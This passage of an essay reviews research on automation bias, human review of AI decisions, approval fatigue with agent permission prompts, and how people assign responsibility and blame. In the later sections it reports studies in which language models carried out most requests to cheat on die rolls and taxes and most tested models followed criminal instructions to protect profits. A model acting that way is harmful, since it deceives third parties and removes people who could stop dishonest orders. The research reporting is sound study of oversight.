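Shaw called the work "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. A participant who gets a puzzle wrong loses, at most, 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery, while a radiologist who misses a tumour may lose a patient and face a lawsuit. Experts can also do things the experiments didn't allow, such as ordering another scan, asking a colleague or seeing the patient. All of this should help them catch more errors than people solving puzzles do.

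The machines in these experiments were wrong unusually often. The chatbot gave a wrong answer half the time, and the mammography ratings were wrong in 12 cases out of 40. Such frequent errors gave people many chances to become suspicious. If they still missed so many, they would probably find it harder to stay alert for an error that comes once in 500 cases. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine were professionals doing a familiar job, but they knew they were in a simulator, so even their case doesn't establish what people do when lives depend on it.

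Some evidence from outside the laboratory comes from students. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that students who could use generative AI for maths practice spent less time on problems and retained less, though the effect depended on whether someone was supervising them. This fits the idea of surrender, but remembering less is different from failing to notice a mistake. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), which is more directly relevant, software engineering students described how they stopped evaluating what an AI wrote once it had changed more of their project than they could follow. When they got stuck, they asked it for more help. They knew something was wrong and felt ashamed and frustrated, but they no longer understood the project well enough to identify the problem.

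In medicine, experiments with deliberate errors cover only some kinds of work. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, reports similar results for chest X-rays and for pathology, where doctors examine tissue samples. In the chest X-ray research, clinicians followed wrong advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. The review adds that no one had run a comparable test on people doing live ultrasound scans, who move the probe themselves and can look again from another angle.

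The experiments also rewarded people for being right, or at least never punished them for it. At NaviHealth, a case manager who caught an error and acted on it could miss a target. Some still noticed errors and recommended more care, but a physician overruled them. Automation bias may therefore have had little to do with Frances Walter's denial. The medical director might have overlooked the notes about her pain, read them but trusted the 16.6-day figure more, or seen that the figure was wrong and cited it anyway.

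## What keeps a reviewer able and willing to disagree?

Each of these explanations of the medical director's conduct calls for a different remedy. The director may have needed more time, more practice at judging such predictions, or a job that rewarded disagreement. Researchers have tested remedies for all three problems, with mixed results.

### Answering for the right thing

Someone who expects to explain a decision has a reason to look for evidence first. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in 2000 with another simulated flight task. They told some students that they would have to justify their performance afterwards, and varied which aspect they would have to justify. Students who had to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both omission and commission. Having to justify something narrower, such as their speed, did not reduce errors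 in the same way.

Whether reviewers question a prediction depends partly on what they have to answer for. NaviHealth's case managers had to answer for whether patients' stays matched the program's predictions, which gave them a strong reason to keep stays to the predicted length and little reason to ask whether the prediction suited the patient.

The effect is less clear among professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave airline pilots a similar test and found that telling them they would have to answer for their performance made no significant difference. Perhaps the pilots already felt as accountable as an experimenter could make them. The pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, and *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports the same pattern among students. But the feeling may not cause the checking, since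 careful people might both check more and feel more accountable.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a smaller experiment in which 52 students used an automated aid to search for targets in a simulated battle. The aid was right either 80% or 60% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors, except among students who had to account for their performance.

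An organisation can easily discourage disagreement by asking for reasons only when a reviewer disagrees with the machine. At NaviHealth, asking for more days took effort that agreeing didn't. A fairer rule would make reviewers explain a random selection of their agreements too. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues that people rely too much on AI partly because of incentives built into the way they work with it, so the fault isn't only theirs. A tired reviewer will probably agree with the machine if checking is extra work that benefits only the patient. Reviewers who do object would benefit from the kind of protection aviation gives people who report mistakes.

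### Thinking before looking

A person who has already seen an answer tends to look for reasons to accept it. Designers have therefore tried interfaces with "cognitive forcing functions", which make people think first. In an influential 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI recommended a replacement and was wrong a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to ask for the advice, wait for it, or give their own answer before seeing it. The table gives the share who picked the right ingredient to replace.

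| | No AI | Advice at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Making people think first more than tripled their success on the questions the AI got wrong, without lowering their overall performance. But they still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. The three ways of making them think worked about equally well, so there was no sign that committing to an answer worked better than waiting. People who liked the system more also did worse when it was wrong, so staff preferences may be a poor guide for a company choosing software.

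Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people who judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tried the idea on longer work. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft, and planted an error in three of the tasks. Before judging the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another considered what would happen if a step in the plan changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

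According to the abstract, the questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively, but they did so only in comparison with the what-if questions. No group differed significantly from the people who answered no questions. When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between the participants, the group with the best raw accuracy ranked worst, so the result is too unstable to rely on. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, although the people who answered them accepted faulty drafts most often.

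*From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial with 70 clinicians that tested whether it matters if the clinician or the AI gives a diagnosis first. Clinicians who made their own diagnosis first averaged 82% accuracy, and those who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85%, but the difference was not significant. In both groups, the AI then summarized where the two opinions agreed and disagreed, and this summary may have mattered more than the order.

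A pause doesn't help a reviewer who is unable to form an opinion. It can also become routine, and someone who has typed a quick first guess two hundred times may no longer think about it. I expect asking for a first judgment to be useful mainly for the record it leaves.

 An organisation that has it can see how often its reviewers gave up a correct view after the machine disagreed.

### Explanations and answers

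*AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 people, in which explanations of a machine's answer reduced overreliance on the machine only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. Suppose a pharmacy's computer flags a dose as too high and gives the patient's weight, 40 kilograms, as the reason. The pharmacist can check the weight in a few seconds. If a program instead lists twenty weighted factors behind a prediction of 16.6 days, the reviewer has more to read but no quick way to tell whether the prediction is wrong.

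*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* fits this account. Participants looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar, tasks in which a good explanation can expose a mistake directly. Some got only part of the explanation so that they would have to work out the rest. This reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions, but the full explanation reduced it more.

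When a machine's advice is harder to check, an explanation may just make it more convincing. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people judged whether tutors had responded correctly to students. When the AI gave written reasons, participants accepted more of its advice, both correct and wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, confident language makes this problem worse, but found no study that tested this directly.

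An alternative is to give reviewers reasons why the machine might be wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that these counter-explanations reduced overreliance by 10–23% when people saw them only when their trust in the machine was high. They helped less when they appeared every time, and in one setting people who always saw them did worse than people who never did.

Reviewers also need to see what they are approving. An AI agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable. For example, it may be allowed to read customer records and to send email, but not to email those records to a stranger. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), people who saw a conventional permission prompt approved 55% of unsafe requests. With a display designed around the consequences of the request, the approval rate was 24%. People who got the same facts as a chronological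 log approved 32.5%, so most of the improvement came from the added information. The difference between the log and the consequence display could be due to chance.

Reviewers with the fuller display also approved fewer legitimate requests, 85.8% compared with 91.7%. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, a far higher share than most reviewers will see. If only one request in a hundred were unsafe, the fuller display would, at the same rates, stop about 31 more unsafe requests in every 10,000 and block almost 580 more legitimate ones. That tradeoff is worthwhile if an unsafe request could empty a bank account, but not if it could only delete a draft.

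*The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024) compared chatbots that gave instructions, answers or both, to study what happens when a tool gives people answers instead of helping them find their own. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), Spatola writes that people relied more over time on formats built for immediate efficiency, especially those that supplied direct answers. When the chatbot later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors.

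A trial of a new tool can therefore mislead the organisation that runs it. In the first months, staff work faster and the tool is mostly right, so managers consider the trial a success. The loss of vigilance shows only when the tool fails. A program that listed three records for NaviHealth's director to read before deciding would have saved less time than one that printed a date, but it would have left more of the judgement to the director.

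### Ninety-six seconds

A reviewer who handles 300 approvals in an eight-hour day without a break has 96 seconds for each. If it takes ten minutes to read a file properly, the reviewer can read 48 files and has no time for the other 252. If the reviewer gives ten minutes each to the 30 hardest cases, the remaining 270 get 40 seconds each, and the reviewer has to recognise the hard cases almost at a glance.

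AI agents make the problem worse because they can ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests from the company's programming agent, which used to ask before running most commands. The approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless, since most commands are safe.

An experiment with 1,053 paid testers replaced one permission request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They refused about 17% of the time when it came early in the session and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

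Anthropic sells the product and wanted to make the automated check the default, which it then did. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where they had no project of their own to lose. But low stakes alone don't easily explain a decline within the session, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

The figures also apply to the common plan of having a machine filter the cases and a person check what gets through. The automated check missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the machine alone. The other 110 would have looked safer because a person had approved them, but they would have been just as dangerous.

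The same users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent showed them before it started work. Some of those rejections were surely matters of taste, but the rejections suggest that people will disagree when asked a few questions about something they understand and care about. They seem to stop disagreeing when asked hundreds of questions about details.

An organisation can find out whether its reviewers are still reading proposals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal, having someone re-examine a sample of their decisions, and planting wrong proposals that the system blocks before they do harm. Airport scanners similarly insert images of fake weapons into pictures of luggage. Planted errors also give reviewers something to find and quick feedback when they miss it. A target for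 rejections would be a mistake, though, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting cases at random.

### What happens to an unused skill

Even a reviewer with plenty of time needs the skill to see what the machine missed. The best-known evidence that people can lose this skill is a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. The study looked at colonoscopies, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres had introduced an AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, but doctors still did some examinations without it.

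The researchers found that in the three months before the AI arrived, doctors detected at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they detected one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without the AI. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If the AI caused the whole drop of six percentage points, about one in 17 of these later patients left with a growth that the same doctors would have found before the AI arrived.

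Using AI may not have caused the whole fall in detection. Nobody assigned doctors to work with or without AI, so other changes over the same period could have contributed. The centres also got much busier, with 1,382 examinations in the later period, counting those with AI, and hurried doctors find fewer growths. When doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the earlier rate. Since these tools usually raise detection, that result suggests a change in the patients or the workload as well as any loss of skill.

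The study is therefore a good reason to worry, but it doesn't settle how large the effect is. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to several months with or without AI, and then tested all of them unaided, would give a better estimate. The Polish centres could notice a fall in unaided performance only because they had kept some examinations free of AI. A hospital that uses the tool for every patient can't check this, and may not find out how much skill its doctors have lost until the system fails.

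### When the machine is better than the reviewer

All these remedies assume that disagreement is worth having. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination did better than people alone but, on average, about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something looked more promising.

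Whether people and AI did better together than either did alone depended most on which was better to begin with. In one experiment, people classified birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they reached only 69%. People who are good at a task seem to be good at telling when to trust the machine, whereas people who are bad at it override the machine in the wrong places.

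Later medical trials are consistent with this. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points more than the physicians without it. In *From Tool to Teammate*, both ways of working together beat the 75% that clinicians achieved with traditional resources. Neither beat the 90% that the AI scored alone, though the differences from the AI's score were not significant. Clinicians working with the AI may have done better in this trial partly because it discussed their reasoning instead of waiting for questions. Companies have since released stronger models, so the gap may now be wider.

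Good reviewers can still do harm when the machine is usually right. Suppose a machine is right in 95% of cases, so it makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases. A reviewer who catches 60% of them corrects 30. If the same reviewer also wrongly overrides 5% of the 950 correct answers, that adds about 48 new mistakes, and the total rises from 50 to 68. Review reduces the number of mistakes only if the reviewer is more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. In general, if the machine is right with probability *p*, this ratio has to be greater than *p*/(1 − *p*), so at 99% accuracy it has to be greater than 99.

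This assumes that all mistakes are equally bad, which they seldom are. When a program recommends ending a patient's coverage, a reviewer who wrongly overrides it makes the insurer pay for some unnecessary days of care, while one who wrongly agrees sends home someone who can't get to the bathroom. If wrongly agreeing is ten times as bad, the required ratio falls from 19 to 1.9, which an ordinary careful reviewer could meet.

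When a scan shows either a tumour or no tumour, it is hard to tell a patient that a less accurate reading was better because a human made it. But the hospital can still keep someone answerable without letting that person overrule every result. A senior radiologist can answer for the choice of system, its known errors and what the hospital does about them, and can explain all this to a patient whose cancer the system missed.

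The case for a human decision is stronger when nobody knows the correct answer in advance. In the experiments, researchers could tell that the AI was better because they already knew which reviews were fake and what disease the patient had. nH Predict could have forecast the average stay perfectly and still been wrong about what Medicare owed Frances Walter, because how long similar patients stayed doesn't determine how long she needed care. Average accuracy also doesn't show who the errors affect. A program that underestimates how much care unusually sick patients need will keep failing them, and it may be worth accepting a few more errors overall to prevent that.

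### Samples, thresholds and appeals

If nobody can check 300 cases a day properly, an organisation can set a threshold so that a person checks only the cases above it. Basing the threshold on a decision's consequences is safer than basing it on the machine's uncertainty, which misses errors the machine makes with high confidence. An insurer could let its program extend a patient's stay automatically but require a person to make every decision to end one. If 40 of the day's 300 decisions would end a patient's coverage, the reviewer has 12 minutes for each, which is enough to read the notes and perhaps phone the nursing home.

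Reviewing a random sample of decisions can help experts find patterns in the errors. An insurer that makes 6,000 decisions a month could have experts re-examine 300 of them at random, without seeing what the machine recommended. If 2% of all the decisions are wrong, the sample will contain about six errors. But there will be about 114 more outside the sample, and the review won't help those patients. Even if the experts find no errors in the 300 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, or 60 patients a month.

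Appeals find errors that neither method does, because the person affected often knows something that isn't in the file. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) criticizes research on human oversight for usually focusing on the professional who uses the system. Ji thinks the central question is whether the person subject to the decision can understand it, question it and help reshape it. An appeal gives that person a part in the review and directs the reviewer's time to cases where somebody has reason to think the decision is wrong.

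Appeals alone are not enough, because most of the patients in the inspector general's figures never appealed, and the people least able to appeal may be the sickest. An insurer should therefore draw much of its sample from refusals that nobody appealed. The insurer also has to tell patients that a program made a prediction about them, since Huberty's clients could hardly dispute a number they had never seen.

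Samples and appeals both work after the decision, so they suit mistakes that someone can still correct. An insurer can pay for days of care it wrongly refused, if the patient is still able to benefit. An appeal can't reverse a missile strike or an unnecessary amputation. Decisions like these still need a person to examine each case beforehand, and that person needs a caseload small enough to make this possible.

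## Do people feel less responsible, and whom do others blame?

A reviewer with time to examine every case may still feel that the machine shares responsibility for the decision, and take less care than they would alone. Psychologists can measure how responsible people feel and how much others blame them, but whether people are actually responsible depends on what they knew and controlled. For example, a case manager can feel guilty about a discharge she had no power to stop, and the public can blame a driver for a fault in the software.

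### From bystanders to machines

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, had students overhear someone apparently having an epileptic seizure. Some students believed they were the only listener, while others believed that one or four more people, whom they couldn't see, could also hear it. According to *Bystander apathy*, 85% of those who thought they were the only listener responded, compared with 31% of those who thought there were four others. Darley and Latané called this diffusion of responsibility, meaning that each person feels less responsible when others share in the situation. Van Rossum (2019) recounts that the students who did nothing seemed if anything more upset than those who reported the seizure, and stayed torn over whether to act until the moment had passed.

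The victim might be no worse off with more bystanders. If five people each had an independent 31% chance of responding, there would be an 84% chance that at least one of them did, almost the same as with a single bystander. Real bystanders watch one another, so their responses aren't independent, but each extra person is still another chance of help. If the other four were machines that couldn't call anyone, and they weakened the one human's sense of duty just as much, the victim's chance of getting help would be only 31%.

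*What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a research review, cites experiments in which the presence of a robot, like that of another person, reduced people's sense of being the author of their own actions. An older review, *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, describes an experiment by Obhi and Hall that drew on the fact that people tend to perceive the delay between their own action and its effect as shorter than it is. Participants pressed a key alongside a hidden partner to produce a tone. The delay seemed shorter with a human partner, even when participants knew that the partner had caused the tone, but not with a computer, even when they knew that they had caused it themselves.

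But misjudging a delay is very different from believing that someone is responsible for a result. In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, researchers asked people directly how responsible they and their partner were for a result. The answers didn't differ significantly between human, robot and computer partners.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) even found the opposite effect. About 1,800 people read about a two-member bank team that had done something wrong, such as discriminating against loan applicants, when it was unclear which member had caused it. People who imagined themselves on the team took 7 to 10 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, if their partner was an AI than if it was a human colleague. They seemed to think the AI had less freedom to act differently. However,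 the harm was imaginary, and it is easier to accept responsibility when you can't lose your job over it.

Hüholt and Szech's participants, who were more willing to hand a moral decision to an AI than to a person, faced a more realistic choice. They could fund a mosquito net for one child or vitamin A for seven children, or let another person or an AI choose. People who delegated rated their own responsibility about three-quarters of a point lower on a five-point scale, and about a quarter of a point lower still if they delegated to an AI. They may have delegated because they already felt less responsible. But the researchers also decided at random whether the donation would be real. When it was, people who could delegate to an AI rated its moral ability slightly higher, but people who could delegate only to a human did not. Some people seem to have talked themselves into trusting the AI because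 they wanted to avoid making the choice.

These results are consistent if how responsible people feel depends on whether they keep the decision. Someone who works beside an AI may see themselves as the only team member who could have chosen differently, while someone who hands the choice to it no longer sees themselves as choosing. No study here compared the two situations directly, so this is only a plausible reading.

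### Rolling a die through a machine

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) covers 13 experiments and tests what people do when a machine can lie for them. In the main task, a standard test of honesty, participants watch ten rolls of a die in private and report each result. They earn one cent for a reported one, two cents for a two and so on. Honest reporting earns about 35 cents on average, while always reporting a six earns 60.

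In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a machine in one of three ways. The table shows roughly how many were honest.

| Who reported | What the participant did | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each result | 95% |
| A machine that follows rules | Specified what to report for each of the six possible rolls | 75% |
| A machine that learns from examples | Picked one of three sets of past reports: honest, sometimes inflated, or always six | 50% |
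| A machine that pursues a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

A second experiment let 801 people choose whether to delegate. About half did, whichever kind of machine they were offered, so the vaguer instructions didn't attract more people. But those who delegated were about as dishonest as the people in the first experiment who had no choice. The pattern also held when the researchers changed the labels on the dial, and when they analysed the reported numbers instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

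Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by deniability. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can tell themselves that they only asked the machine to do well, and so avoid seeing themselves as a liar. This is harder for someone who gets much the same result by writing the rule "if I roll a one, report a six", because they have put the lie into words.

Deniability can't be the whole explanation, though. Writing explicit rules offers hardly any, yet honesty still fell by 20 points, which the researchers hadn't expected. Merely having something else file the report seems to make lying easier. *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* describes a similar result. People had $10 to divide with a stranger and could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer. About 35% did so, although it took much longer, and they gave the stranger less. (Selfish people may have been more likely to involve it.)

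Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues, in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, tested whether people cheat through a machine because they can claim not to know what it will do. Telling people which setting produced which behaviour did not reduce cheating, but wording that drew attention to the moral meaning of each setting did. So people may be willing to cheat knowingly, as long as nothing makes them acknowledge it.

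Matthias argues that a person who gives a machine a goal loses responsibility as they lose the ability to predict what it will do. These experiments suggest that people can feel less responsible even when they can still predict what the machine will do. Köbis and colleagues asked a separate group what a machine would do after learning from each set of examples, and the most common answers were correct. A participant who picked the set in which every report was a six therefore had little reason to be surprised by the result. This supports the second camp's view that people are responsible for the risks they choose to take. It also supports the third camp, because the designers of the instructions changed how people behaved.

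A management target can work much like the dial. At NaviHealth, it was enough to set a percentage and leave others to work out how to meet it. Nobody had to write a rule requiring case managers to end coverage for patients who couldn't dress themselves.

### Asking in plain language

Most people now instruct AI systems in ordinary sentences, the same way they could instruct a person. Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions for the die-roll task, some for a human and some for a language model. The writers said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. The study found no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more often than they asked people.

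The researchers then repeated the study with a tax task. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare their earnings, knowing that 35% of what they declared would go to the Red Cross. This time they were slightly more dishonest when they delegated to a machine. On average, they intended a machine to declare 83% of their income and a person to declare 85%.

The larger difference was in what happened to the requests. The researchers recruited another 975 people to carry out the die-roll instructions and paid them a bonus for doing as they were told. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports how many requests for complete dishonesty each side carried out:

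| | Human agents | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Taxes | 26% | 61% |

Many people gave up their bonus to stay honest, even when the researchers secretly gave them instructions written for a machine. The wording therefore doesn't explain why machines behaved differently. In further die-roll tests, Llama 3.3 carried out 79% of requests to cheat, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 98%. General reminders about fairness and integrity helped a little. A sentence at the end of the user's instructions that forbade misreporting die rolls under any circumstances worked best. That is hard to do in practice because somebody has to anticipate each kind of cheating.

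Those models are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the tasks with current ones. Related tests have had mixed results. In *Blind Refusal* (2026), models helped users get around legitimate rules only 4.2% of the time. But in *I must delete the evidence* (2026), researchers told 16 models to protect a company's profits, and 12 of them followed criminal instructions in at least half of the trials. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the four that resisted, although it had almost always agreed to lie about dice. So a model that refuses to cover up a violent crime may still help someone cheat slightly on a tax return.

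This is some of the best evidence for the fifth camp. Clerks may refuse a dishonest order, and a manager who gives one has to do so in person or at least by email. If software replaces the clerks, the manager is still fully responsible for the order and may be no more dishonest than before, but fewer people can stop the order or report it afterwards.

### One button left

In Köbis's experiments, people could choose how honest to be, but a system's designers may also take the choice away from a reviewer. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone on ten short flights. Every flight had a problem, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and the overseer had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending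 on the group. In the first nine flights, the right action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone had experienced at least one crash before rating their own responsibility.

People with two available actions felt about as responsible as people with six. Only those with one felt less responsible, and they also felt that they had understood less and had less to do with the crash. They made the best decisions, because the only action available to them was the right one. More surprisingly, people with two actions did no better than people with six. The AI removed the worst actions first, so it was probably removing ones that few people would have picked anyway.

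Designers therefore have to choose between preventing the most crashes and making the person feel responsible. Leaving one button leads to the fewest crashes, but the person then contributes only a click and knows it. The person needs at least two buttons to feel responsible, and in this experiment adding the second gave up all of the improvement in safety. Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should demand a human overseer when the safest design leaves that person nothing to decide. An organisation that keeps someone at the screen in those circumstances mostly gains a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for failures they could not control.

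The dilemma is most severe when the AI is nearly perfect and the overseer is a beginner, as they were here. A real system would sometimes grey out the only safe action. The overseer would then need to recognise the mistake and restore the action, which an experienced drone pilot might well do. Where no human can improve on the machine's decisions, it would be more honest to let it act and hold the deployer responsible for choosing it.

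On the tenth flight, nobody could have prevented the crash, yet people who'd had a choice of actions still felt responsible afterwards. Some of them may have been thinking of earlier crashes that they could have avoided. This also creates a temptation for designers, who could easily produce the same feeling by adding a second button that makes no difference, which Sterz and colleagues would call a pseudo-option. So the experiment supports the third camp's demand for a real choice, but it suggests that asking staff how responsible they feel is a poor way to test whether they have one.

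### Drivers and doctors

People who hear about an accident afterwards may judge it differently from the person at the controls. Their judgments of automated cars seem contradictory at first. A 2020 study by Edmond Awad and colleagues looked at cars in which a human and a machine share the driving. When both made a mistake, people blamed the machine less than the human. A 2021 study by Matija Franklin and colleagues compared a self-driving car with a car driven by a person, and people blamed the machine more.

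Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, note that the result depends on what researchers compare. Observers can judge a machine severely when it drives alone but leniently when a human is beside it. If so, a carmaker could reduce the blame its software attracts by putting a person behind the wheel, even if that person doesn't make the car safer. The fourth camp would expect this, and the charges against the operator in the Uber crash fit the pattern. But the prosecutors were applying the law, and we can't infer their reasons from answers to a questionnaire.

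Jurors may judge doctors more harshly for disagreeing with an AI. In 2021 Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a physician whose patient had come to harm after a drug treatment. If an AI had recommended the standard dose, people judged the physician more kindly for following the advice than for overriding it. If it had recommended an unusual dose, a physician who rejected the advice and gave the standard dose got no comparable protection. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors were more likely to find against a radiologist who missed an abnormality if an AI had flagged it than if the AI had missed it too.

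Jurors see only the case that went wrong, which is a problem even if it seems fair to expect more of a radiologist who had a warning. Suppose an AI marks 50 suspicious spots, 49 of them harmless, and the radiologist correctly dismisses those 49 but wrongly dismisses the other one. The lawsuit will be about that one mistake, and a radiologist who fears such a lawsuit will order more tests whenever the AI marks a spot, including for patients who don't need them.

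Blame of this kind pushes doctors towards following the machine even when their own judgment is good. A hospital that wants doctors to disagree with the machine when they should will have to record why they overrode it, and support the doctors whose reasons were sound at the time.

### Hiding behind a machine

If observers are lenient towards people who use machines, a manager could delegate unpleasant decisions to a machine to avoid the consequences. An early experiment suggested this might work a little. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022), 149 people solved logic puzzles that determined someone else's pay. Each could submit their own answers or rely on a delegate, which was another participant for some and an equally good algorithm for others. The person whose pay was at stake could then raise or cut the decision-maker's earnings.

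People gave about 44 cents more to someone whose machine delegate got the answer wrong than to someone who got it wrong themselves. When the delegate was human, the difference was only about 10 cents, which could easily be chance. The evidence for the 44-cent difference is also weak, and the researchers didn't report a direct test of whether the two differences were different. Even those who failed received a small reward on average, so failure wasn't exactly punished. People also weren't significantly more likely to delegate to the machine, so they don't seem to have expected any leniency.

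Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, ran a larger and better test, though it concerned advice instead of delegation. Participants chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity. Some first read advice from GPT-4 or from a person, which recommended either the selfish option or the generous one. Then 633 other people could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish each choice, and every point they spent took three from the decision-maker. The table shows how much they spent punishing the selfish choice.

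| Advice before the selfish choice | From a person | From an AI |
|---|---|---|
| To be selfish | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| To be generous | 6.21 | 6.03 |

They spent 5.41 points when the decision-maker had received no advice. So bad advice excused selfishness a little, and ignoring good advice made it look worse. It made no difference whether a person or a machine had given the advice. When the evaluators divided responsibility between adviser and decision-maker, they assigned more of it to people who had followed an AI than to people who had followed a human, but they didn't act on that opinion when doing so cost them money. This supports the second camp's claim that machines have not created a wholly new kind of excuse, since following a machine's bad advice excused people about as little as following a person's.

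When Nyilasy's participants judged someone else on the bank team, they also held that person between 9 and 14 points more responsible if the partner was an AI. So two of the more recent studies give little evidence that people can avoid blame by working with a machine. The more lenient result comes from a case in which the machine itself carried out the act. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern. In some of its stories, either a person or an AI asked the other to make money, and the other independently decided to hack banks. Readers put more blame on whichever of them did the hacking. It may therefore be easier to escape blame by letting a machine act than by acting on its advice.

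These findings don't show who deserves the blame. If a manager gives an AI agent a profit target and never asks how the agent meets it, the manager controls the risk and is responsible for it, even if observers blame the agent.

### Where the machine's share goes

Some observers do blame the machine. A court can't fine it or make it pay, so its share has to go to someone else or disappear. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues gave 199 Americans the role of jurors in cases involving generative AI, such as one about a leaked manuscript. First they could divide the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. About 36% of them gave the AI a share in at least one case. These people weren't noticeably more inclined than the others to think of AI systems as having minds. The researchers then told everyone that an AI is not a legal person and can't be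 at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three jurors in the manuscript case started with identical answers:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A, second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | n/a |
| Juror B, second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | n/a |
| Juror C, second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | n/a |

Juror A gave the AI's whole share to the company that had deployed it. Juror B scaled up everyone else's shares roughly in proportion. Juror C moved blame onto the victim and the user, and reduced the company's share. If the victim had lost $100,000 and the court reduced the compensation by the victim's share of the fault, Juror C's first answer would cost the victim $10,000 and the second $25,000.

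How common this is depends on how much blame the deployer should bear. If the deployer should take the AI's whole share, as a carmaker would for a faulty brake, some of that share went elsewhere in 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI. If it is acceptable to scale up everyone's share, as Juror B did, the figure is 27%. The first standard seems fairer when the system itself was at fault, because removing the AI from the list gave neither the victim nor the user any more control. It seems less fair when the user caused the trouble by misusing a system that worked properly.

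Danaher warned that people who can't punish a machine may look for a scapegoat, and Juror C is close to an example. The fourth camp can add that the deployer benefits when people do this. But most participants never blamed the AI. Real jurors also discuss a case together, and they don't see a form with a line for the software. The experiment may have created some of the problem by inviting people to blame the AI and then telling them they couldn't.

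## What happened when institutions let a system decide?

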